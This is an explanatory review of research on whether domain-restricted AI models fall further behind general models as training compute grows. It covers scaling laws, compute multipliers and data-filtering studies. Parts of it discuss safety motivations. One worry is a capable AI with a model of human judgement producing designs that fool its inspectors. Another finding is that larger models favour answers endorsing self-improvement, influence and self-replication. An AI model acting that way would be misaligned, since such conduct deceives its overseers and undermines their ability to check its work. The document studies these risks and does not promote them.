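# Whether the capability gap between general and domain-restricted AI models widens with scale

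## General and domain-restricted models, and what it means for the gap to widen

Developers train a general AI model on data from many fields, usually including a great deal of human-written text. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are familiar examples. Developers train a domain-restricted model from the start on data from only one field or a narrow set of fields, such as chemical structures or weather records. Researchers disagree about how the difference between the two kinds of model's performance on the same task changes as developers use more computing power for training. In its own field, the restricted model might fall further behind the general one, keep pace with it, or catch up.

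### What counts as a specialist

People use the word "specialist" for three different kinds of system and often confuse them. The domain-restricted model is the rarest. The adapted specialist, a general model that a developer trains further on one field, is far more common. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that developers usually make domain-specific models this way today, with some notable exceptions. *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the main hazard of adaptation as catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training erodes the model's general abilities. The third kind of system has a purpose-built architecture, such as AlphaFold, whose designers shaped the network itself around predicting how proteins fold.

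Only the domain-restricted model gives direct evidence about the effect of leaving out general data. Suppose a hospital tunes a general model on medical records and the result beats the original on medical questions. This shows that the extra medical training helped, but not how the model would have done without the web text it was first trained on. Comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because the two also differ in architecture and training objective. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that most AI models for science come from academic and government institutions, while industry dominates general-purpose AI, so a comparison of the best system of each kind is probably also a comparison of how much money was spent. The informative experiment is to train two models with the same architecture and compute, varying only the data, and test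 both on the same unseen material from the field.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) tested models that fall between the two categories. They mixed a small share of field data into web text from the start of pretraining, then fine-tuned on the same data. On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model with this early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model that met the proofs only during fine-tuning. On chemistry, early exposure closed only 23 percent of the gap between the two sizes. On symbolic music, the advantage of early exposure grew with model size. These results are not clear evidence for specialisation, because at least 95 percent of the pretraining tokens in these comparisons were still general web text. The experiment tests when field data should enter training, and leaves open what a model loses without general data.

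### Why anyone would accept the restriction

If general data helps, the main reason to leave it out comes from AI safety. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the example of using a very capable AI to design a city's mass transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of human judgement, it may have found a design that appeals to the inspectors but serves the city badly, and the inspectors lose what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material, so that a higher score reveals less about what the student knows.

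Their second worry is bugs. They think a small design error could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them, and that the worst outcomes of a mistake depend on the system having information about what humans value. But they concede that it is unclear how to make good use of a system that doesn't understand what people want, that even a puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, and that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well on some tasks.

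A 2020 proposal called "STEM AI" would have developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools to check that it reasons about nothing outside that sandbox, which should exclude both its overseers and its own situation. At the time, even people who liked the proposal didn't know whether such training would scale as well as training on language. This matters a lot to the plan because a lab in a competitive field might accept a small, fixed performance penalty for a safer system, but a penalty that grew with every generation of models would be much harder to accept.

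Michaud and colleagues make a broader case for narrow tools. A coding assistant carries a lot of knowledge that programmers will never need, and a smaller network without it would be cheaper to run. The smaller network might also lack dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and be easier to understand and verify. Part of their work is on pruning, which removes components from a general model to leave a small, specialised one. Pruning serves the efficiency motive well but does much less for Kumar and Garrabrant's, because the general model has already learned about people and some of that knowledge may remain. Building a system that never modelled people requires restricting the data from the start of training.

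### Loss, size, data and compute

Measuring a gap requires a score, and the basic score for a language model is its loss. During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains loss as the model's average surprise per token, so lower is better. If the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, its surprise was one bit; if it gave a probability of one eighth, its surprise was three bits. The same idea works for sequences of atoms or musical notes.

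Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. According to OpenAI figures collected in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code. Anthropic uses Anthropic code, so the slopes of the two companies' losses are comparable but the levels are not, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Comparing a restricted model with a general one likewise requires the same test material and a loss that does not depend on how each model splits that material into tokens.

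Loss falls in a fairly regular way as training grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula, now the standard scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on finite data. Researchers estimate the constants A and B and the scaling exponents α and β from the runs. The exponents set how quickly each extra loss shrinks as N or D grows. If α is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters cut the extra loss from finite network size roughly in half, and halving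 it again takes another factor of ten.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens than this ratio suggests, because small models cost less to run.

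The formula describes existing runs better than it predicts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used for fitting, and its errors increased with the difference in compute. Claims about what a restricted model would look like at a scale where nobody has trained one usually depend on this kind of extrapolation, so they should have wide error bars.

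### Transfer and interference

For a chemistry model, D is the number of chemistry tokens. For a general model, it is less clear which tokens should count, because most of them are not about chemistry and may help or hurt performance on it. Transfer is the improvement on one field that comes from training on another. Interference is the loss of performance on one field that comes from also training the model on another.

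Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measure how training on many language pairs affects translation of a single pair. They take the loss of a model trained on that pair alone, subtract the loss of a model trained on many pairs, and divide by the first loss. A positive result means the other languages helped, and a negative result means they interfered.

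*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measures the same thing in training tokens. It takes the loss a model reaches after 42 billion tokens of one language, then counts how many tokens a model needs to reach that loss when half its data are in a second language. If the bilingual model needs exactly 84 billion, it has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, so the second language had no effect and the score is zero. The score is positive if the model needs fewer tokens (transfer) and negative if it needs more (interference). Average scores were negative even for pairs of languages with a common script (−0.23), and more so for pairs with different scripts (−0.39), although some closely related languages helped one another.

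The zero point in that test favors the mixed model by allowing it twice the training, so beating the restricted model at equal compute is harder. A general model with chemistry as 1 percent of its data gives up 99 of every 100 chemistry tokens that the restricted model could have trained on, and it wins only if the rest of its data makes up for them. Longpre and colleagues build this trade into the scaling law by replacing D with effective data, which is the target tokens plus the tokens from each other source, weighted by how useful that source is. Their formula also discounts repeated data, which may help the general model, because once the restricted model has trained on all the chemistry text that exists, each further pass over it adds less.

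### Three readings of "widening"

A claim that the gap widens with scale could mean several things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. The simplest question is whether a gap exists now at a particular size. A single comparison can answer that, but it can't show a trend. A second question is whether the difference in scores grows or shrinks as both models get more compute. A third is how many times more compute the restricted model needs to match the general one, and whether that factor, the compute multiplier, rises with scale.

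The difference in scores and the multiplier can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below give each model's loss above the irreducible level at a starting budget and at 100 times that budget, assuming that this loss falls as a power of compute.

| Invented case | Budget | General model | Restricted model | Difference in loss | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exponent | 1× | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
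| Same exponent | 100× | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| General model improves faster | 1× | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| General model improves faster | 100× | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 7.6 |

When the exponents are equal, the difference in loss halves, but the restricted model still needs the same multiple of the general model's compute to match it. When the general model improves faster, the difference still shrinks a little, but that multiplier more than doubles. In both cases, looking only at the losses would give the impression that the restricted model was catching up. The multiplier is more useful for the safety proposals because it measures how much more compute is needed to make up for leaving the data out.

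A gap in benchmark scores can widen merely because companies put more reinforcement learning into their general models, even if the missing data plays no part. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss predicts well how strong a model is after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. According to oaoage, Anthropic's figures show three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models gain capability at a fixed loss about half as fast as the open-weight frontier advances overall.

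### Two opposing expectations

On one view, the advantage of broad training should grow with model size. In a small network, every extra field competes with chemistry for parameters, while a large one has capacity left over after learning the common material. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) supports this point about capacity. Among models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks in their data, and they showed less interference between tasks. If interference fades while transfer persists, the general model's relative performance should improve. Some skills may also depend on simpler ones that a narrow dataset hardly contains. Ho (2026) has a related hope for the natural sciences, and in *Building an AI Polymath* proposes one model across their many disciplines and data types in place of today's separate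 ones. Still, less interference only reduces the harm from training on other fields. For the gap to widen, those fields must also keep improving the model in ways that more chemistry data would not.

The opposing view is that a field with enough data of its own needs nothing else. Every parameter of a restricted model serves the field, and if general data is mainly a substitute for scarce field data, it should stop helping where field data is plentiful. Michaud and colleagues find that some skills need broad training, but they give self-driving cars as a case that does not need a broad corpus of text. Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* distinguishes language models, which reason over what people have written, from "simulators", which learn physical dynamics directly from data and pick up structure that language alone cannot represent. Some experimental support comes from Longpre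 and colleagues, who found that starting from a multilingual model gave an early lead, but training from scratch on the target language overtook it after roughly 144 to 283 billion tokens. The compute penalty for training on many languages was also largest for English, the language with the most data. However, languages resemble one another more than fields such as chemistry and cookery do, so these numbers may not carry over to scientific fields.

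Much of the disagreement is about what general models learn from data outside a given domain. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may be a large collection of separate, task-specific circuits, in which case a competent narrow model needs only the circuits for its own domain. Or its ability may come from a single algorithm, in which case a narrow model as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

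## Measuring the gap as a multiple of training compute

If a general model trained with compute C reaches a certain loss on test material from the field, and a restricted model reaches the same loss with compute C_r, the compute multiplier at budget C is M(C) = C_r / C. A value below 1 means that the restricted model needs less compute to reach that loss.

How M changes with scale depends on the scaling laws of the two models. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has separate terms for model size and data, but it reduces to a single power of compute if the developer always divides the budget between them in the best way. The two losses within the field are then:

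L_g(C) = E_g + a_g / C^(α_g)

L_r(C) = E_r + a_r / C^(α_r)

The letter g marks the general model and r the restricted one. As before, E is the irreducible loss and α is the scaling exponent. The constant a sets the size of the reducible loss, the part above E that more compute can remove.

### When the multiplier stays constant, grows or becomes infinite

Suppose the two models have the same irreducible loss and the same exponent. Setting L_r(C_r) equal to L_g(C) and solving for C_r / C gives

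M = (a_r / a_g)^(1/α)

C has dropped out, so the multiplier is the same at every compute budget. It can still be large, because reducing loss takes more compute when α is small. A restricted model whose reducible loss is 20 percent higher needs 3.4 times the compute to close the gap if α is 0.15, but 38 times if α is 0.05.

If the exponents differ, C stays in the formula:

M = (a_r / a_g)^(1/α_r) × C^(α_g/α_r − 1)

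If the general model improves faster, the exponent of C is positive and M grows without limit. If the restricted model improves faster, M shrinks and eventually falls below 1.

For example, suppose the general model has an exponent of 0.06 and the restricted model has 0.05, and compute C is measured in units of the budget at which they tie. The ratio of the exponents is 1.2, so M = C^0.2. The table gives each model's reducible loss as a share of its value at the tie.

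| Compute | General model | Restricted model | Difference | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 10^5 | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.061 | 10 |
| 8 × 10^7 | 0.335 | 0.402 | 0.067 | 38 |
| 10^10 | 0.251 | 0.316 | 0.065 | 100 |
| 10^15 | 0.126 | 0.178 | 0.052 | 1,000 |

The difference in loss between the two models peaks near a training compute of C = 8 × 10^7 and then shrinks, but the multiple of compute that the restricted model needs to match the general model keeps rising. Whether the gap widens beyond that peak therefore depends on the measure. At C = 10^10, the restricted model's reducible loss is only 26 percent higher than the general model's, but the restricted model would need 100 times as much compute to match it.

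The multiplier becomes infinite if the restricted model has the higher irreducible loss. At some finite budget the general model's loss falls to E_r, a level that the restricted model approaches but never reaches. That budget is

C* = (a_g / (E_r − E_g))^(1/α_g)

If the restricted model's irreducible loss is 0.3 higher than that of the general model in the example, C* is about 5 × 10^8. If it is only 0.1 higher, C* is about 5 × 10^16. Small experiments could easily miss a limit that high.

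With unlimited data from the field, both models should approach the same ideal predictor, and so the same irreducible loss on a shared test. Their irreducible losses can differ when the field's data run out, or when the test material doesn't resemble what the restricted model trained on. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the second cause in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*. They trained models on six datasets, ranging from web text to code, and fitted a separate irreducible loss for each combination of training set and test set. Even when two datasets looked similar, the lowest loss that a model trained on one could approach on the other was sometimes much higher than the loss from training on the other directly.

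Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much exponents vary with data. When they paired models of equal size and token count, the ratio of the exponents on two datasets was typically between 0.88 and 1.13. If the exponents of a general and a restricted model differed by a ratio of 1.13, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise M by a factor of only about 1.8. But they took these ratios from each model's loss on its own kind of training data, so the ratios measure how much faster one dataset is to learn than another, not the gap between two models on a shared chemistry test.

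### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers already use training compute as a common unit for other kinds of improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare techniques such as tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning, whose benchmarks have different scoring scales. The paper calculates a technique's compute-equivalent gain by measuring a model's score at compute C with and without the technique, estimating the compute C′ at which a model without it would reach the higher score, and dividing C′ by C. Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If the technique is training on broad data, the compute-equivalent gain is M(C).

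Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally start from the weaker model and measure how much compute the improvement saves. The two definitions give different multipliers whenever the gain changes with scale. In the worked example, a restricted model needs 100 times the compute to match a general model trained at 10^10, while a general model needs one 46th of the compute to match a restricted model trained at 10^10. Both figures come from the same pair of curves, so anyone quoting a multiplier has to say which model's compute it starts from.

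*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute and reports a case where it grows. The paper compares Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Both were trained on the same web text and had an irreducible loss of about 1.9, but the Transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. At the compute budgets typical of 2017, the fitted curves give a factor of about 77. With these exponents, M grows roughly as C^0.39.

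Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested are worth about the same factor at every scale. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer barely changed its exponent (0.089), and switching to an older optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also made little difference. So a growing multiplier is possible but seems unusual among algorithmic changes, which is a reason not to assume one for data without measuring it. They never varied the dataset.

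Their results also show how sensitive an extrapolated multiplier is to the scaling exponents. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. They extended their curves to 2023 compute budgets, added some estimates from other papers, and put the total gain from algorithms at 3,360 times. When they varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. A restricted model's multiplier at the scale of today's largest models would be extrapolated in much the same way.

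### Removing medicine from the training data

The most striking multiplier from changing the data comes from Rathi and Radford (2026). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests whether developers can keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability by removing the relevant text before pretraining, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, scaling the amount of data with model size as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and used a classifier to find the medical content.

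Medical content was removed from the training data in two ways. Document filtering drops every page that the classifier labels as medical. Token filtering keeps the page but stops the model from learning to predict the medical tokens, and a stricter version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder. Token filtering therefore excludes medical phrases on pages about other topics while still training the model on the ordinary sentences in medical pages.

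At the largest size, strict token filtering caused a slowdown of about 7,000 times on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with one 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size because the filtered models had smaller exponents on medicine. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which borders on medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

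The figure of 7,000 is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. If this multiplier keeps growing with scale, a filtered model would need more than 7,000 times the compute of the largest unfiltered model to match it. The figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, because the equivalent unfiltered model would be smaller than those in the main experiments. It would have only about 22 million parameters, since compute grows roughly as the square of model size when data grow in proportion to size. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn medicine from the few examples that slip through the filter or from documents in their prompts.

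The study shows that a multiplier can grow with scale when a model never trains on the field being tested, as when someone asks a chemistry model about law or about its own overseers. This is encouraging for the safety proposals, which rely on the model staying ignorant of such subjects, because the restricted model fell further behind a general model as both grew. It would be a mistake to quote 7,000 as the penalty for specialisation, though, because a chemistry model taking a chemistry test has kept the data for that field and lost only the rest. For that case, the relevant numbers from filtering studies are those for the retained fields.

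Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without data from selected fields. The gap between them widened with scale on the removed fields but stayed small on the retained ones. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.196 for models trained on the full data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both kinds of model gained about 0.23.

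Removing one field from the training data can improve a model's performance on others. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) replaced biology text with more general text, keeping total compute the same. It reports the change in loss as a "compute penalty", a percentage of training compute. On biology the penalty was 95 to 96 percent. On culture, geography and history it was −10 to −15 percent, an improvement, because the model had more of that material to learn from. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the penalty was 7 percent under a weak filter and 67 percent under a strict one. The strict filter also removed text on topics bordering biology, so the 7 percent figure is better evidence that biology text helps a model learn related fields.

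These studies don't test anything close to full restriction, though. In one of Roland and colleagues' main experiments, the four removable fields together had about 1 percent as much text as the core data, so the model could still draw on nearly all the other data when learning each retained field. A model restricted to chemistry would lose almost all of that data at once. The finding that removing one small neighbouring field does little harm to performance in another is weak evidence that removing all the other fields would be similarly harmless.

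### Which gaps close as general models grow

A related question is whether a general model's weaker subjects catch up with its stronger ones. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with between 10^18 and 10^20 operations each, 85 on each of three large text collections. They then compared how quickly loss fell on different kinds of test material. Their relative scaling law is

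G(F) = γ × F^(Δβ)

F is training compute, and G is the loss on the material of interest divided by the loss on a baseline. The constant γ represents the initial disparity. Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the exponent for the material of interest, so the gap widens when Δβ is positive and closes when it is negative.

The gaps between academic subjects narrowed as training compute grew. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the models trained on openly licensed text started with the humanities 29 percent behind science and engineering, social science 16 percent behind and a miscellaneous group 19 percent behind. At 10^20 operations, all three were within 5 percent of science and engineering. The gaps also tended to narrow on the two collections of web text, although on one of them the humanities still ended 12 percent behind.

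With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percent for Canadian English, stayed about level for Singaporean English, and widened for Sri Lankan English (0.5 to 0.9 percent) and Nigerian English (0.3 to 0.8 percent). On the openly licensed text, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other but finished about 5 and 2 percent behind American English, respectively, so a test at the smallest scale would have missed the difference. Varieties with more English speakers online when the test texts were collected tended to improve faster, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 across the three collections.

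Held and colleagues also looked at statements associated with AI risk. With more compute, models assigned higher probability to answers that favoured self-improvement, influence and self-replication. The probability of answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction rose little or not at all.

The relative law has no term for irreducible loss, which complicates the results for English. If Nigerian texts are inherently harder to predict than American ones, the ratio of the two losses will rise as the reducible part shrinks, even if the models learn both equally well. More importantly, every comparison here is between two tests of the same general model, so none shows how a restricted model would have done on either test. The method of fitting a slope across many budgets still applies to comparing general and restricted models, since these gaps moved in different directions and their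 size at one budget didn't indicate which way they would go.

Held and colleagues also tested the effects of model size and data separately. When they enlarged the models but kept the number of training tokens fixed, the relative standing of the English varieties shifted much as before. When they trained one small model on more tokens, all the varieties improved together and their relative standing hardly changed. This suggests that comparisons of general and restricted models should vary size as well as data.

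### What spoils a comparison

When both models score near a benchmark's maximum, more compute hardly changes either score, so a difference of half a point can translate into almost any multiplier. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high compute-equivalent gain may only mean that extra compute barely improves the baseline. For example, they estimated gains for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM language model with further training on scientific papers. On two easier benchmarks, the extra training was equivalent to about 5 times the compute. On a harder mathematics benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave 1,700 times, but a direct comparison of models supported only "more than 67". The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where weak models are guessing. For this reason, Rathi and Radford could not use exam questions on their smaller models and relied on loss instead.

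Unequal tuning can produce a compute multiplier even where there is no real gap. When Gundlach and colleagues trained an LSTM with the dropout settings that earlier work recommended (dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training), its loss was 6.5. Without dropout, it was 5.9. On their fitted curve, that difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute, roughly the entire gap between the LSTM and the Transformer at the easier of their two loss targets. To guard against this, they searched for the best learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, separately for each architecture and at many sizes. Developers have spent years finding good settings for web text, and a chemistry model that borrows them could look worse than it would with settings tuned for chemistry. So could a model whose developer splits the compute budget badly between model size and data.

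Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, usually favours the general model, because the web contains many benchmark questions with their answers. If larger models memorise more of them, contamination alone could make the multiplier seem to grow. It can also affect restricted models, since a field's own literature may contain its standard tests. In biology, removing exact copies isn't enough, because related proteins have similar sequences. Maiwald and colleagues therefore removed training sequences that were evolutionary relatives of the test sequences.

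Comparisons with specialists adapted from general models often leave out the compute used in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training run. Counting only fine-tuning therefore makes the specialist's training compute look at least a hundred times smaller than it was, and the omitted pretraining is mistaken for a saving from specialisation. Many specialists can be built from one general model, so it may be reasonable to divide its training compute among them.

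The hardest error to spot is confusing a lack of data with a lack of compute. The multiplier assumes that the restricted model can use its extra compute, which normally requires more data from the field. If no more data exist, a large M reflects a shortage of data, even though it is measured in compute. A narrow dataset that gives better results than a broad one in a small experiment might also give worse results in a large one, since according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), when data are scarce and compute is plentiful, models do best with no filtering at all, even of text that developers usually consider harmful to training.

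Maiwald and colleagues show how much a shortage of field data differs from a shortage of compute. Their 3-billion-parameter model had lost much of its ability to predict viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored it. This took about 14 to 24 × 10^18 operations, less than half a percent of the compute in the original training run. To separate the two shortages in a restricted model, researchers would have to increase field data and compute one at a time, holding the other fixed.

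## How the benefit of broad pretraining changes with model size

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) separately varied model size and the amount of Python training data. One group of models started from random weights and trained only on Python. A second group trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then on the same Python. A third did the same, but half of its first-stage data was code in other programming languages. Model sizes and Python datasets each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and every model trained until its loss on unseen Python stopped improving. The Python-only models are strictly domain-restricted, while the others are adapted specialists.

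When the Python dataset was small and fixed, the restricted models stopped improving beyond a certain size. The pretrained models kept improving as they grew, though more slowly than they would have with plentiful data. The restricted model's compute multiplier then becomes infinite.

### Effective data transferred

Hernandez and colleagues measured the benefit of pretraining in characters of Python. Their measure, the effective data transferred (D_T), is how much more Python a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would have needed to match the pretrained model's loss. For a pretrained model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times that amount of Python.

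When field data were scarce, D_T followed a simple law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters in the training set and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 1.9 × 10^4, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the transferred data by 10^0.38, or about 2.4.

Dividing by D_F gives the data multiplier, which is roughly how many times larger pretraining makes the Python dataset seem:

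D_T / D_F = k × N^0.38 / D_F^0.82

Ten times more Python data divides this multiplier by 10^0.82, or about 6.6. The multiplier grows with scale only if field data grow more slowly than about N^0.46, because N^0.38 must grow faster than D_F^0.82. If a developer makes a model 100 times larger, the multiplier rises only if the field data grow less than about 8.4-fold. The table gives the changes for a tenfold increase in parameters.

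| Growth in field data | Change in transferred data | Change in data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | ×2.4 | ×2.4 |
| ×2.9 | ×2.9 | unchanged |
| ×10 | ×3.6 | ×0.36 |

The last row matches Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation to increase data in proportion to model size. As models grow, a field that can supply fresh data at that rate should depend less on pretraining, while a field with a fixed archive should depend on it more. So the 2021 law predicts a widening gap only for fields whose data lag well behind the growth of models.

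Hernandez and colleagues also found that the law fit only when the Python dataset was at most a tenth of the amount that would bring the model within about 1 percent of its loss with unlimited Python. They borrowed their training settings from earlier work on text, tested only one target field, and could not find a good formula for the loss of the Python-only models. The exponents were measured on one pair of datasets, so the threshold of N^0.46 could be quite different for chemistry.

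Pretraining on the mixture of text and other programming languages gave the same β of 0.38, but k rose to 2.1 × 10^5 and α fell to 0.096. These constants imply that the mixture transfers about 11 times as much as text alone when there is almost no Python, but only about 2.4 times as much at 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that β depends on the architecture and the target field, and that α reflects how close the two kinds of data are. They had expected a bigger benefit from related languages, and concluded that training on the target field is much better where enough data exist.

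The ordinary text contained some Python, which might explain the benefit of pretraining on it. Before any Python training, the larger text models did about as well as models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. To test whether stray code was responsible, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If it were the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so most of the original benefit probably came from the rest of the text.

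Pretraining looks less beneficial when measured by compute than by data. With 300 million characters of Python, the pretrained models did better for a given amount of training compute, and their lead grew sharply with model size. With about 30 times more Python, the best results at each compute budget were similar for the pretrained and Python-only models. But both comparisons left out the compute used for pretraining. Had Hernandez and colleagues counted it, the Python-only models would have done better for a given amount of compute on the larger dataset.

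### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining hurt small models that had ample Python to train on. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million parameters reached a lower loss when they trained on Python alone. Some small pretrained models never caught up with those trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the Python that a model of their size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, based on the idea that pretraining sets the weights in a form that is hard to change with later training. They cautioned that better tuning might fix it and that large models might behave differently.

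Ossification is the clearest case in which a domain-restricted model beats an adapted general model of the same size. If it persists at scale, restricted models could outperform adapted ones in data-rich fields. Today's general models also train for far longer relative to their size than 2021 models did, which could make ossification worse.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, examined this with more than 450 training runs on models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained models on D_1 tokens of web text and then continued on D_2 tokens of code or mathematics. Their law for the final loss is

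L = A × D_1^(−α₁) × D_2^(−α₂ + α₃ log D_1) + E

More pretraining lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, through the first power term in the formula. But it also shrinks the exponent on D_2, the amount of field data, so each additional token of that data helps less. Taken literally, the formula implies that beyond a certain amount of field data, extra pretraining makes the final model worse.

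Liew and Kato looked for that crossover but did not clearly find it. They took trained models with 15 million parameters, doubled their size by copying layers, and continued training up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, where random variation between runs obscured the differences. They didn't see the crossover in a larger model either. The slowing of progress is well supported, but the reversal remains an extrapolation.

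A similar slowdown appeared when Liew and Kato enlarged a trained model and continued training it on the same web text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually beat one grown from a trained model half its size. The field didn't change, so at least part of the slowdown seems to come from reusing heavily trained weights. A general model that sees chemistry from the start of pretraining might avoid that part. This fits the results of *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, where early exposure to field data cut the pretraining tokens needed to reach a given final loss by a factor of 1.4 to 1.75.

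Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on the instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on some reasoning tests. They found no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

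This might mean that large models don't have the problem, or only that it appears later in their training. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so a test that stops at 3 trillion doesn't show which explanation is right.

Springer and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, tuning the learning rate for each of six fine-tuning datasets. Very long pretraining eventually hurt performance on the new task for two small classification datasets. For code and mathematics, it hurt performance on general text instead. A specialist model that loses some general knowledge may still be excellent in its field, so much of what Springer and colleagues call overtraining is not ossification in the 2021 sense.

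### The transfer gap

Hernandez and colleagues kept the pretraining data fixed, so their law cannot show how much a field would gain from unlimited pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, estimated this with a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

L(p, f) = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

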